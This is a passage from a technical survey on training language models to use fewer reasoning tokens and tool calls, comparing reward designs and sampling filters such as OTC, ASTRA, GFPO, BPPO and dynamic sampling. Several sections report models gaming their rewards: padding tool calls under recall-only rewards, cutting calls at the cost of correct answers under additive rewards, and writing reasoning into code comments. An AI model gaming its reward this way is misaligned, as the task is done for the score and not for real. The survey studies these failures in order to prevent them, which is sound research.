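Rewarding correctness alone does not teach a model to be brief on easy problems. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a trillion-parameter model without worked examples, tracked simple questions that the model answered correctly on its first rollout. Responses to these questions kept getting longer throughout training, which the paper calls length inertia. This makes sense because short and long answers receive the same reward on a question the policy always gets right, so the model can carry over habits from harder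 problems without penalty. The direction-based reward would not help either, since its length term is zero when every answer is right.

One group of methods separates the choice of whether to think from the choice of how long to think. *Learning When to Think* (2025) first trains a model to keep using both a thinking mode and a direct mode, then rewards it for correctness under a larger token budget. The balance between modes held in this second stage, but responses became too long. A third stage then rewards correct answers for being shorter than other correct answers to the same question, and wrong answers for being longer than other wrong ones. Rewarding long wrong answers brings back the incentive that led to repetition under the cosine reward.

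*SelfBudgeter* (2025) trains the model to predict a token budget from the problem's difficulty and rewards it for keeping to that budget. The reward peaks at a length slightly below the budget for correct answers and slightly above it for wrong ones. With a 10% margin and a 2,000-token budget, these lengths would be 1,800 and 2,200 tokens. The reward also includes a term that depends on the budget itself. The approach relies on the model being able to judge difficulty at the start, but a problem may look routine until the first method fails.

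More effort also can't make up for a skill the model lacks. On *ELAIPBench* (2025), a test of how well models understand AI research papers, QwQ-32B wrote the longest reasoning of the models compared and had the lowest accuracy. About half of its reasoning consisted of self-checks, and in many of them the model just restated the question and started again. *IWIBench* (November 2026), a benchmark in which models edit another model's weights to change its behaviour, found no consistent benefit from higher reasoning settings. The leading model, 6.1-sol, scored 0.425 at low, 0.460 at medium and 0.455 at high.

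A policy can learn from training when more tokens usually help, but whether two more points of accuracy justify doubling the length depends on how the answer will be used, which the policy can't learn from the problem alone. This is the strongest argument for letting the user set the budget, as L1 and Beam do, and asking the model only to use as little of it as it can.

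## Penalties on actions in agents that use tools

In an agent's rollout, the policy reasons, calls a search engine or runs code, and reads the result. It repeats these steps until it answers or reaches a limit on calls or turns. Trainers usually leave the text that tools return out of the loss, since the policy did not write it.

A penalty on the policy's own tokens misses much of the compute, money and time that a rollout with tool calls uses. A search query of 20 tokens can return thousands, some services charge for every call, and the user has to wait while each tool runs. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that each result also stays in the context, so the model processes it again on every later turn. If each call returns 2,000 tokens, the model processes 110,000 tokens of results over a run of ten calls and 420,000 over a run of twenty, although caching can avoid some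 of this work.

An agent can act too much or stop too soon. Ye and colleagues examined 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that need tools. In 83% of the runs, the agent could have dropped at least one tool call or merged it with a neighbouring one, and this was true of 68% of all calls. *WebSeer* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes search agents that stop too soon, settling on a plausible answer from the first few results instead of checking it or looking for more evidence. A penalty on calls discourages needless searching, but it can also make an agent stop even sooner.

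### When extra calls cost nothing

*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer chemistry questions with software tools. One version of the reward measured only recall, the share of the calls in a reference solution that the agent also made, so extra calls couldn't lower the reward. After 100 training steps, the agent averaged 18.33 calls per question, compared with 3.15 in the reference solutions, and half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used. It achieved 98% recall, but in 97% of runs it used up its call budget without answering.

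The problem disappeared when the reward also included precision, the share of the agent's calls that were in the reference solution. Recall and precision are usually combined as their harmonic mean, called F1. If a question needs three calls and the agent makes those three and fifteen others, recall is 1, precision is 3/18 and F1 is 0.29. An agent that makes only the three has an F1 of 1. With F1 rewards, the chemistry agent stayed within 0.1 of the reference number of calls and always finished. To expose such faults, the study skipped the usual imitation training, so the failure may be more extreme than in an ordinary training run.

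*ASTRA* (2026) uses a similar reward for jobs made up of several sub-tasks. Its formula simplifies to

reward = 2 × sub-tasks solved / (sub-tasks in the job + tool calls made)

Under this rule, another call is worth making if its chance of solving a further sub-task is more than half the current reward. An agent that has solved two of four sub-tasks in four calls has a reward of 0.5, so it should make another call if the chance is above 25%. An agent that has solved no sub-tasks has a reward of zero, which another call cannot lower.

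*ASTRA* also trained with each half of the reward separately. With recall alone, the number of turns rose rapidly until training collapsed. With precision alone, turns dropped sharply, and training collapsed later. The drop makes sense because an agent that solves one sub-task with one call already has perfect precision, and further calls can only lower it. Training with the combined reward remained stable.

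Another option is to charge only for calls beyond a budget. The penalty in *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) is

R_efficiency = −α × max(0, calls − B) / B

where α sets the strength and the budget B is larger for tasks whose reference solution has more calls. Two calls too many cost α/2 when B is 4 and α/6 when B is 12. The budget counts calls instead of steps, so an agent that correctly makes three calls in parallel pays nothing extra.

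### Comparing a run with the fewest calls that worked

These rewards need a reference solution or a known list of sub-tasks. For most questions, nobody knows how many calls are necessary, and the number depends on what the model already knows. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, estimate it from the policy's own successes. Their method, OTC, records the fewest calls n in any correct rollout for a question, and scores a rollout with m calls as follows:

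r_tool = sin(πm / (m + n)) if n is at least 1

r_tool = cos(πm / (2m + c)) if n is 0

The first line is a simplified form of their formula. The constant c, which they set to the maximum number of calls or turns, controls how quickly the score falls. The reward is r_tool for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives the reward for a correct answer with c = 4. A dash marks a case that does not last, because a correct rollout with fewer calls resets n.

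| Calls made | Fewest known: 0 | Fewest known: 1 | Fewest known: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

The version for PPO, which does not compare several rollouts for the same question, uses the cosine formula throughout.

Whether the trainer multiplies or adds the two scores can change which behavior earns more reward. Suppose an agent is right 20% of the time without searching and 50% of the time after three searches. Under the cosine rule, the product averages 0.20 without searching and 0.29 with three searches, so the agent earns more by searching. If the trainer adds the scores instead, the averages are 1.20 and 1.09, and the agent earns more by not searching. Wang and colleagues found that with addition, the model increased its reward by making fewer calls without getting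 the answer right.

Multiplication doesn't fully protect accuracy. If the agent were right 40% of the time without searching, it would get a higher reward by never searching, even though its accuracy would fall by ten percentage points.

The next table compares training with and without the OTC reward. The Natural Questions models could use a search engine, and the AIME models could run code.

| Test and model size | Algorithm | Accuracy (%) | Calls per question |
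|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 3B | PPO | 40.3 → 35.5 | 1.74 → 1.01 |
| Natural Questions, 3B | GRPO | 40.4 → 44.4 | 1.43 → 1.01 |
| Natural Questions, 7B | PPO | 44.9 → 44.6 | 3.28 → 1.04 |
| Natural Questions, 7B | GRPO | 39.9 → 44.4 | 1.70 → 0.99 |
| AIME 2024, 1.5B | GRPO | 23.3 → 20.0 | 2.2 → 1.1 |
| AIME 2024, 7B | GRPO | 36.7 → 36.7 | 2.1 → 0.7 |

The largest reduction, 68.3%, was for the 7B model trained with PPO. Without OTC, that model searched almost twice as often as the same model trained with GRPO. Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt in the search experiments to tell the model to call tools only when necessary, so the reward may not explain the whole reduction. They kept the original prompt in the code experiments, where calls still fell by half or more. Accuracy fell most clearly for the smaller search model trained with PPO, by almost five points.

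*AdaTIR* (2026) criticises OTC for consistently losing accuracy, citing a 14.2% drop as an example. That matches the relative fall from 23.3% to 20.0% in the table, a difference of one AIME problem out of 30. AdaTIR's method, which adjusts the reward to a problem's difficulty, gained 6.6 points on AIME 2024 with 44.4% fewer calls than its baseline. But AdaTIR allowed one call per problem and OTC allowed three, so the comparison is weak evidence of which reward is better.

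A penalty on tool calls can also shorten responses. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims against figures and tables, added OTC's efficiency term to its reward. Calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and average response length fell from 2,760 tokens to 1,362, while accuracy rose by four to five points on two benchmarks. Length fell by 51% and calls by only 30%, so the reduction in calls probably doesn't explain all of the reduction in length.

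Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, also compare a rollout with the fewest calls that have worked, but use the difference instead of the ratio:

tool score = e^(−λ × max(0, m − n)) if the answer is good enough

tool score = 0 otherwise

The trainer weights this tool score and adds it to a score for the answer. With λ = 0.5, one extra search lowers the tool score from 1 to 0.61, whether the shortest successful run used one search or six. OTC penalizes an extra search less in long investigations, lowering the score by 0.13 when the shortest successful run used one search and by less than 0.01 when it used six.

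LightSearcher made 39.6% fewer searches than ReSearch, an earlier search agent, and took 48.6% less time per question, with similar accuracy on four benchmarks. Its training process also added written lessons from earlier runs to the prompts, so these reductions don't measure the effect of the penalty alone.

Both methods are vulnerable to lucky guesses. If one rollout correctly guesses a yes-or-no answer without searching, the lowest known number of calls for that question becomes zero, and every later rollout that looks up the answer loses reward.

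### Budgets that stay fixed

Ye and colleagues object that a target based on the policy's own rollouts moves as the policy changes. They set each task's budget before training instead. A judge model takes a successful run from an existing dataset, reduces it to the essential steps, and lists the evidence those steps need. The number of steps is the budget B. The cost of a new run is then

u = (calls + repeated calls) / B + share of the evidence never found

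A repeated call therefore counts twice. A successful run earns

reward = 1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u))

where tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the reward between 0.5 and 1.5. A failed run earns partial credit for the evidence it found, but always less than any successful run.

The value of γ determines how much each call reduces the reward. Each training prompt has a low-effort tag, a high-effort tag, or no tag, and γ is larger for low effort. A single model thus learns two ways of working, and the user chooses between them with the tag. The table uses a budget of four calls and illustrative values of γ.

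| Successful run | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 calls, all evidence found | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| 4 calls, all evidence found | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 calls, one of them repeated, all evidence found | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 8 calls, all evidence found | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| No calls, no evidence found | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the agent receives the same penalty for missing evidence as it would for using its whole budget. OTC would give that run the highest possible reward, because the agent answered correctly without a search. Wang and colleagues want models to rely on their own knowledge where they can, and argue that needless calls stop them from developing it, whereas Ye and colleagues want answers to rest on evidence. Ye and colleagues' rule suits questions where a guess is likely to be wrong or out of date, but it gives too little reward to a model that knows the answer.

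Models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters were each trained at two effort settings, giving six trained models. On GAIA, five of the six solved more tasks than the original models with fewer tool calls, and the sixth solved as many with 58.6% fewer. On four sets of questions that need several searches, the success rate held steady or rose for the smallest and largest models, but fell for the 9-billion-parameter model at both effort settings. Because the comparison is with the models before this training, some of the gain may come from practice at the tasks rather than from the penalty.

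Other developers give the agent a numerical budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told agents their total and remaining budget at every turn and compared eleven training objectives. The budgets covered tokens, tool calls or steps, mostly in AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out everyday requests.

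Two of the objectives treat overspending differently, and this changes when an agent should stop. A run that exceeds its budget earns 0 under one and −1 under the other. An agent near its limit can always stop without finishing the task and earn 0. If overspending also earns 0, the agent should always carry on. If overspending earns −1, it should carry on only when it is more than 50% likely to finish the task within budget, the same threshold as with a penalty of −1 for wrong answers.

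The fixed negative reward was generally best at keeping agents within their budgets. A smoother penalty, which grows with the amount of overspending, most often gave the highest success within a given budget. No objective was best on every measure. Most budget-aware rewards let a training run continue past its budget so that the agent can still learn from successes that go over budget.

### Charging for submissions and needless calls

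A count treats a useful search and a pointless one alike. He and colleagues leave searches free and charge for answers. During training, their agent can submit an answer, see its score, and continue working if the score is too low. The reward for correctness is

R_correct = r × α^T

where r is the answer's score, T is the number of submissions, and α is at most 1. With α = 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.90 on the first submission, 0.81 on the second and 0.73 on the third. Without the discount, the agent could submit guesses until one worked.

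The discount also makes checking worthwhile. Suppose an agent is 60% sure of its answer and would certainly correct a wrong one after seeing its score. Submitting immediately gives an average reward of 0.864. If another search would make the agent 90% sure, searching first gives 0.891. The difference is small, but the habit of checking matters in tests, where the agent can submit only one answer.

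Another approach is to judge each call separately. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that call a tool because of an irrelevant feature of the prompt. They trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which usually need a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually need code. In one experiment, every factual question began with a tag that looked like a web index entry. After training, the agent searched on 40.1% of school mathematics problems with the tag and 0.9% without it.

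Rewarding only the final answer does not discourage such a search, because the agent can ignore the result and still answer correctly. The solution by Yang and colleagues was to have a small language model judge whether each call was necessary:

reward = correctness − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

With this reward, the agent searched on only 0.2% of problems, whether or not they had the tag. Its accuracy on tagged problems was 92.8%, compared with 83.0% without the penalty.

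The penalty is so large that a correct answer with two unnecessary calls earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with none, and a third unnecessary call lowers the reward below that of the wrong answer. The reward therefore depends heavily on the judge's labels, which are based on whether a competent model would need the tool. The model in training may be weaker than that. For example, a small model that makes arithmetic mistakes may need a calculator for a sum that the judge labels as trivial.

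### A charge that cost no accuracy and one that did

The size of a penalty can matter as much as its form. In *Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval*, Chen, Zhou and Wu (2026) trained a model to search a collection of images by following clues from one image to the next. The policy, which is not a chat model, selects an image, backtracks or stops, and can take at most 16 actions. The reward was 1 for stopping at a correct image and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty λ for each action.

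Without a penalty, runs became longer during training and reached the action limit more often. Penalties of 0.02 and 0.05 both shortened runs. Accuracy stayed about the same with the 0.02 penalty but fell with the 0.05 penalty.

The higher penalty may have done harm because the task required the policy to recover from dead ends. Suppose a policy may have followed the wrong clue and needs six more actions to try another. At a penalty of 0.02 per action, those actions are worthwhile if they raise the chance of success by more than 12 percentage points. At 0.05, they must raise it by more than 30 points, and with a smaller gain the policy gets more reward by stopping with an uncertain answer.

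Like a flat penalty per token, a penalty on actions could lead the policy to stop before finishing the task to reduce its total penalty, and a penalty that is safe for one task may be too high for another.

### When agents stop using their tools

*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training may discourage an agent from exploring its tools, so that it learns to avoid them instead of learning when they help.

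A penalty on searches can keep an agent from learning to search well if it applies from the start of training. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each search a penalty of 0.1. An agent that writes poor queries might be right 30% of the time with or without a search, so its average reward is 0.2 if it searches once and 0.3 if it doesn't. With practice, it could be right 60% of the time when it searches, for an average reward of 0.5, but it may stop searching before it gets that practice.

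Ye and colleagues saw such a collapse in a comparison run, where their 27-billion-parameter model drifted towards making no tool calls under a conventional efficiency reward. Once no rollout in a group makes a call, there is no evidence in that group that a call would have helped. The models that learned to abstain from every question got stuck in the same way.

Their remedy adds a successful run from the dataset to every group. If all of the policy's own rollouts fail without making any calls, this run raises the group's mean, so the failed rollouts receive negative advantages. Training makes the successful run more likely only when it scores above the mean, and never makes it less likely. The added run and the penalty for missing evidence together kept the number of calls well above zero at all three model sizes.

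Some developers pay for effort instead. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, trained a search agent for cases where a search engine finds the right page only if the query uses the right name or keywords. Such an agent may need to rephrase its query many times. Their bonus is

R_effort = min(0.005 × number of tool calls, 0.15) × R_accuracy

R_accuracy ranges from 0 for a wrong answer to 0.9 for a fully correct one. Before any penalties, a correct answer earns 0.945 with ten tool calls and 1.035 with thirty, and calls beyond thirty add nothing. A wrong answer earns no bonus for calls. A half-correct answer with thirty calls earns 0.52, well below the 0.9 for a correct answer with no calls.

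The cap limits padding but doesn't remove the incentive for it. If every answer in a group is correct, the rollout with the most calls, up to thirty, gets the highest advantage unless another penalty offsets the bonus. Nong and colleagues also divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, so even this small bonus can have a large effect on easy questions. Their nine-billion-parameter model improved from 51.1% to 59.8% on one search benchmark, but training also used a larger context and removed old search results from it, so the improvement doesn't show how much the bonus helped.

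Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, penalise only steps that reveal nothing new. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, an agent may try the same impossible action until it runs out of steps, or go back and forth between a fridge and a microwave. They subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever the environment returns a message the agent has already seen in that run.

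If a run has 20 steps and 12 different messages, the penalty applies to eight steps. Extra steps add no penalty if each brings a new message. This is the main difference from a penalty on every action, which also penalizes exploration.

The rule also discourages impossible actions the agent hasn't tried before. When every impossible action produces the same error message, the rule penalizes each one after the first, even if the actions differ. Training therefore pushes the agent to learn what an action requires, as well as to avoid repeating itself.

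Dupty and colleagues argue that the penalty is hard to evade because the agent chooses its actions but not the messages it receives, so it must reach a new situation to avoid the penalty. A bonus for each successful step would be easier to exploit, because an agent could earn it by repeating one harmless action. In ALFWorld and an online-shopping simulation, the penalty raised success rates and reduced both invalid and repeated actions. Matching messages exactly works less well for tools whose output varies each time. It can also penalize an agent for returning to a place it has already seen, even when it needs to go back.

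### Composer 2

Composer 2 is a programming agent from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained it from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, in simulated versions of real editing sessions. Cursor wanted quick solutions to easy requests and longer work on hard ones, so it added a curved penalty to the reward:

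C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x measures the total effort in a rollout, and k and q set the shape of the curve. One more unit of effort adds about (1 + kx)^(−q) to the penalty. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, each unit adds about 1 at the start, 0.5 when x is 3, and 0.1 when x is 99. With q = 0, every unit would add the same amount.

Cursor reasons that a user notices every extra step on a task that needs only a few tool calls, but hardly notices one more among hundreds. The curve above also reduces the extra pressure that a fixed penalty per unit of effort puts on hard tasks. If rollouts range from 1 to 2 units of effort on an easy task and from 8 to 16 on a hard one, the curve makes the reward difference about 3.5 times as large on the hard task, instead of eight times.

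The effort x is a weighted sum of six quantities:

- thinking tokens
- tokens in tool calls
- tokens in the tools' output
- tokens in the final message
- the number of tool calls
- the number of turns

Because tool output counts toward the penalty, an agent that prints a whole file to find one line is also penalized for the rest of the file. Counting turns separately from calls makes the penalty smaller for parallel calls than for sequential ones. An agent that reads five files one after another makes five calls in five turns, while one that requests them together makes five calls in one turn. Cursor reports that Composer 2 learned to make several calls in parallel, which a penalty on calls alone would not have rewarded.

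Like Arora and Zanette, Cursor omits division by the standard deviation to keep trivial savings from dominating training on tasks the agent can already do.

During training, Cursor watched for unwanted behaviour and sometimes added rewards to correct it. At times, for example, the model began to write long chains of thought in code comments or stopped using any tool except the terminal. The company also penalised poor tool calls, such as creating a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished.

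Cursor does not attribute these habits to the length penalty. The penalty may have encouraged the reliance on the terminal, because one command can read, search and edit several files, replacing several tool calls. It is a less likely cause of the long comments, because comments written into a file are part of a tool call and their tokens count towards x. Moving reasoning into comments would lower x only if those tokens had a lower weight than thinking tokens.

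## Choosing which problems and which answers to train on

A developer can also change response length while keeping the reward the same, by choosing which rollouts to use in the update. They can choose which problems to sample, how many answers to draw for each, or which answers to keep.

The best-known selection rule is dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* uses to choose problems. The trainer samples and scores a group of answers to each problem, discards any group in which all the answers are right or all are wrong, and samples further problems until the batch is full. It discards these groups because a group whose answers all get the same score provides no training signal for GRPO. According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), dynamic sampling improved *DAPO*'s accuracy more than any of the recipe's other changes.

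### What dynamic sampling does to difficulty and length

The table gives the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers, and so survives.

| Policy's success rate on the problem | Groups that survive |
|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 15% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% |
| 30% or 70% | 94% |
| 50% | 99% |

The batch therefore leans towards problems of middling difficulty. As the policy improves, easy problems drop out and harder ones, which need longer answers, replace them. When the reward is only for correctness, this shift is no reason to expect dynamic sampling to lengthen responses, because the discarded groups had no effect on the policy anyway. Removing them gives each update more groups to learn from, without changing the balance of easy and hard problems among those groups.

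*Learning from Hard Prompts* argues that dynamic sampling tilts training because, on hard problems, it amplifies the advantages of wrong answers far more than those of right ones. Suppose the policy solves a problem 5% of the time. A wrong answer has a non-zero advantage only if at least one of the other seven answers in its group is right, which happens in 30% of cases. Dropping the all-wrong groups therefore multiplies the average advantage of a wrong answer by about 3.3, while the average for a right answer hardly changes. The arithmetic is correct, but these are averages per answer, and dropping groups also leaves fewer wrong answers. Within each remaining group the advantages still add up to zero, so the total push against wrong answers grows by the same factor as the total push towards right ones.

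Dynamic sampling matters more when the reward contains a length penalty. *DAPO*'s rule filters groups by correctness alone, so it discards those in which every answer is right. A length penalty has its greatest effect in these groups, so discarding them removes much of the pressure to be brief on easy problems.

Liu, Dong and colleagues found that dynamic sampling had a clear effect on response length when they trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Responses settled at about 2,000 tokens without it, whereas with it they shortened quickly and then grew again as the policy used more of the limit. They think easy problems, on which all 16 answers were right, came to make up nearly 40% of the batch and drew the policy towards very short answers. That is hard to reconcile with their formula, which gives every answer in such a group an advantage of zero. More likely, a full batch of informative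 problems let the policy learn harder ones sooner, and those need more tokens.

### Keeping easy problems in the training set

Changing the problem set before training is different, because moderately easy problems do produce some mixed groups. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shorter but not Worse* that many developers cause length growth by removing easy problems to save compute. The policy then earns its rewards mostly on problems that need long answers.

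In one study, researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model on a set weighted towards moderately easy problems, leaving out only those the model always solved. A second, shorter stage used harder problems. Both stages limited responses to 16,000 tokens and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In tests with a limit of 42,000 tokens, average response length over six benchmarks fell from 11,491 to 5,712 tokens, and average accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.6%.

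All of that rise comes from one benchmark of olympiad problems, where accuracy went from 4.6% to 47.4%. The original model averaged almost 30,000 tokens there, so many of its answers may have been cut off at the length limit. On the other five benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 73.1% to 72.8%, a small loss given how many tokens were saved.

It is less clear that the easy problems made the responses shorter. More than 15% of responses hit the token limit at the start of training, and a limit shortens responses by itself. Bounhar and colleagues compare their model with the untrained one, not with a model trained on hard problems under the same limit. Responses to the easiest mathematics benchmark also grew slightly, from 1,792 to 1,893 tokens, which would be surprising if easy problems had taught the model to be brief.

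### How many answers each problem gets

A small group of sampled answers often fails to show that a problem is worth training on. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model that solved 26.5% of problems with one attempt and 81.3% with 256. For a version partway through reinforcement learning, 35.3% of groups of four were entirely right, compared with 10.2% of groups of 256. Dynamic sampling discards problems whose answers are all right or all wrong, but only after generating those answers. If it keeps discarding the hard problems, the policy never learns to solve them.

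Xiong and colleagues instead draw more answers for problems where correct answers are rare. One version of their method estimates each problem's success rate from earlier training, and another keeps sampling until it has collected enough correct answers. They report that training converges up to twice as fast as with GRPO within the same overall budget.

Unlike dynamic sampling, this changes the balance of difficulty, so it can be expected to change length. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) also varies the number of answers per problem. Its seven-billion-parameter model was trained without a reward for length, but throughout training its responses were about 300 tokens longer than those of a GRPO model trained with the same compute.

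### Group Filtered Policy Optimization

The most direct way to steer length by selection is to draw many answers and train only on the short ones. *Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, 2026) does this with Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO). The trainer samples a larger group of answers than usual and keeps the top k, ranked either by length, shortest first, or by reward per token, which favours answers that are both right and short. It computes the mean and standard deviation of the rewards from the kept answers alone and gives the rest an advantage of zero.

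The table shows an example with a group of eight answers, of which four are right and the three shortest are kept. For comparison, it also shows a length penalty that subtracts 0.05 per thousand tokens from each right answer's score.

| Length in tokens | Answer | GRPO | GRPO with penalty | GFPO, three shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Wrong | −0.94 | −0.93 | −1.15 |
| 1,500 | Right | +0.94 | +1.05 | +0.58 |
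| 2,000 | Right | +0.94 | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| 2,500 | Wrong | −0.94 | −0.93 | 0 |
| 3,000 | Right | +0.94 | +0.89 | 0 |
| 4,000 | Right | +0.94 | +0.78 | 0 |
| 6,000 | Wrong | −0.94 | −0.93 | 0 |
| 9,000 | Wrong | −0.94 | −0.93 | 0 |

A length penalty ranks every right answer by length, and in an easier group it would make the longest ones less likely. GFPO doesn't reinforce long right answers, but it doesn't make them less likely either, so it avoids the objection in *DRPO* that length rewards discourage valid reasoning. However, if the score is only 1 or 0 and all the kept answers are right, their advantages are all zero. GFPO then does nothing to reduce padding on problems the policy always solves, where a penalty is strongest.

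Ranking by reward per token makes this more common. In the group above, it would keep the right answers of 1,500, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and the policy would learn nothing from them because they all have the same score. Ranking this way needs a score that can differ between two right answers.

Shrivastava and colleagues report that keeping the shortest answers cut length inflation in Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning model by 46% to 71% on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Ranking answers by reward per token cut it by 71% to 85%. Accuracy held up in both cases. Length inflation is the extra length that reinforcement learning adds, so the percentage saving in total tokens is smaller. If GRPO lengthened a model's answers from 10,000 tokens to 14,000, cutting the inflation by 71% would bring them to 11,160 tokens, 20% fewer than with GRPO.

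### When the shortest answers are wrong

GFPO does not reinforce a wrong answer for being short. If two of the three shortest answers are wrong, the right one gets an advantage of +1.15 and the wrong ones get −0.58 each. If all three are wrong, they have the same score, so their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the longer answers that were right. This will happen most on hard problems, where short attempts tend to fail, so the filter tilts training towards problems with short solutions. Shrivastava and colleagues also propose a version that estimates difficulty during training and devotes more resources to harder problems.

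A less obvious problem is that GFPO can fail to discourage long wrong answers. In the table, GRPO makes the wrong answers of 6,000 and 9,000 tokens less likely, while GFPO leaves them alone. Multiplying each answer's advantage by its length and adding the results gives a rough measure of the effect on average length, with a negative total meaning that it falls. This treats the eight answers as separate options whose odds shift with their advantages. The total is about −7,500 for GRPO, −7,900 for the penalty, and +900 for GFPO. On this group, GFPO would therefore lengthen responses slightly, even though it is meant to shorten them, while plain GRPO would shorten them.

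If right and wrong are swapped, so that long answers are mostly correct, the effects on length reverse for the two methods without a penalty. GRPO lengthens responses strongly and GFPO shortens them slightly. By this arithmetic, keeping the shortest answers mainly weakens the effect of correctness on length. That helps when longer reasoning earns more reward and responses are growing, but when long answers are mostly wrong, it removes the main pressure toward shorter responses.

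Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found something like the second case. They used GFPO with two models of 1.7 and 1.5 billion parameters, drawing 16 answers per problem and keeping the eight shortest. Responses grew throughout training, and by the later stages they were longer than with the DAPO baseline, which had no length control. They suggest the same cause, that the filter stops the policy from learning from long wrong answers. Early in training GFPO appeared to be working, but only because their software averaged length after the filter had removed the longest answers. Measuring the length of every answer drawn avoids this error.

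They tested one setting on two small models, so the failure doesn't refute the original result. But the failure does suggest that a developer should check whether long answers are mostly right or mostly wrong before choosing this filter.

### Keeping one right answer and one wrong one

In *BPPO*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) avoid groups without a signal by keeping only the shortest right answer and the shortest wrong one. They found that right answers to the same problem change the model's weights in similar directions to one another, and that the same is true of wrong answers, which suggests that one of each carries most of the information. They compute advantages from the full group before discarding the other answers.

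If one answer in eight is right, it gets +2.47 and the kept wrong answer gets −0.35. If seven are right, these become +0.35 and −2.47. The rarer outcome always gets the value with the larger magnitude, and when only one answer in the group has that outcome, it is kept whatever its length. A long answer that is the only wrong one for an easy problem therefore still gets its full penalty, whereas GFPO would probably have dropped it.

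The table compares this selection with GRPO and with CPPO, an earlier method that keeps the same number of answers but chooses those that contribute most to the update. Each cell gives accuracy and average length, and each figure is the mean of three runs.

| Benchmark and model | Answers drawn | GRPO | CPPO | Shortest right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 8 | 75.7%, 259 tokens | 75.5%, 286 | 76.2%, 177 |
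| GSM8K, 1.5B | 16 | 76.6%, 263 | 76.9%, 266 | 76.5%, 161 |
| MATH, 3B | 8 | 45.3%, 361 | 45.9%, 418 | 45.7%, 233 |
| MATH, 3B | 16 | 46.0%, 375 | 46.2%, 414 | 46.1%, 193 |

CPPO also trains on fewer answers, but its responses were longer than GRPO's, so the shortening came from choosing short answers. That choice left accuracy unchanged. The full method also trains on only the opening part of each kept answer. Responses then became slightly shorter still, with accuracy at most 0.7 points below GRPO's in these four settings. All of these answers are a few hundred tokens long. Passing over long correct answers in training may do more harm to a model that writes 10,000 tokens and backtracks along the way.

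Selection can also make responses longer. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, whose rewards for length led to padding, describes training on only the long right answers and the short wrong ones. In the group of eight, this could mean keeping the right answers of 3,000 and 4,000 tokens and the wrong ones of 1,000 and 2,500. The rough total is then about +3,000, so responses get longer even though the reward doesn't depend on length.

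### Filtering and penalties on equal compute

A fair comparison would give each method the same computing time and vary its strength, because any one setting shows a single point on the trade-off between length and accuracy. Nohara and colleagues built such a comparison for three other methods. One was Arora and Zanette's rule. The second, called ALP, charges more for length on problems the policy usually solves:

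reward = correctness − β × length × max(success rate, 1/G)

Here β sets the strength and G is the number of answers in the group. The third was *DRPO*.

On the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length with all three methods. Comparing models after 576 GPU-hours each, instead of after the same number of steps, did not remove the peak. A penalty could also improve accuracy. With a four-billion-parameter base model, the best ALP setting scored 24.7% on the 2024 AIME with about 6,600 tokens, while the run without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000.

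Nohara and colleagues left GFPO out of this comparison because they could not reproduce the shortening. Zhao, Song and colleagues measured training time carefully, but against GRPO and CPPO, neither of which penalises length. The evidence therefore suggests that length penalties are more reliable than filters, but it does not settle whether a filter that works gives better accuracy at the same length.

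Liu, Dong and colleagues did not test a filter on length, but their results give a reason to expect only a small difference. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with several length rewards, including a plain token limit, a cosine penalty and LASER, and kept the rest of the training recipe fixed. The rewards gave different points on roughly the same trade-off curve between length and accuracy, and none beat the others on both. That curve was better than the one for LASER's released models. The optimisation recipe, including dynamic sampling, seems to have mattered more than the form of the penalty.

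### The cost of answers that never enter the update

Dynamic sampling uses extra compute because it discards some of the answers it generates. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a model for Chinese school mathematics, found that it generated up to three to nine times more samples per batch. Some came from groups with no training signal, but many were usable answers left over once the batch was full. The developers tried saving these for the next batch.

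The cost rises steeply at the extremes of difficulty. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how many answers a trainer must draw, on average, to get at least one right and one wrong answer to the same problem:

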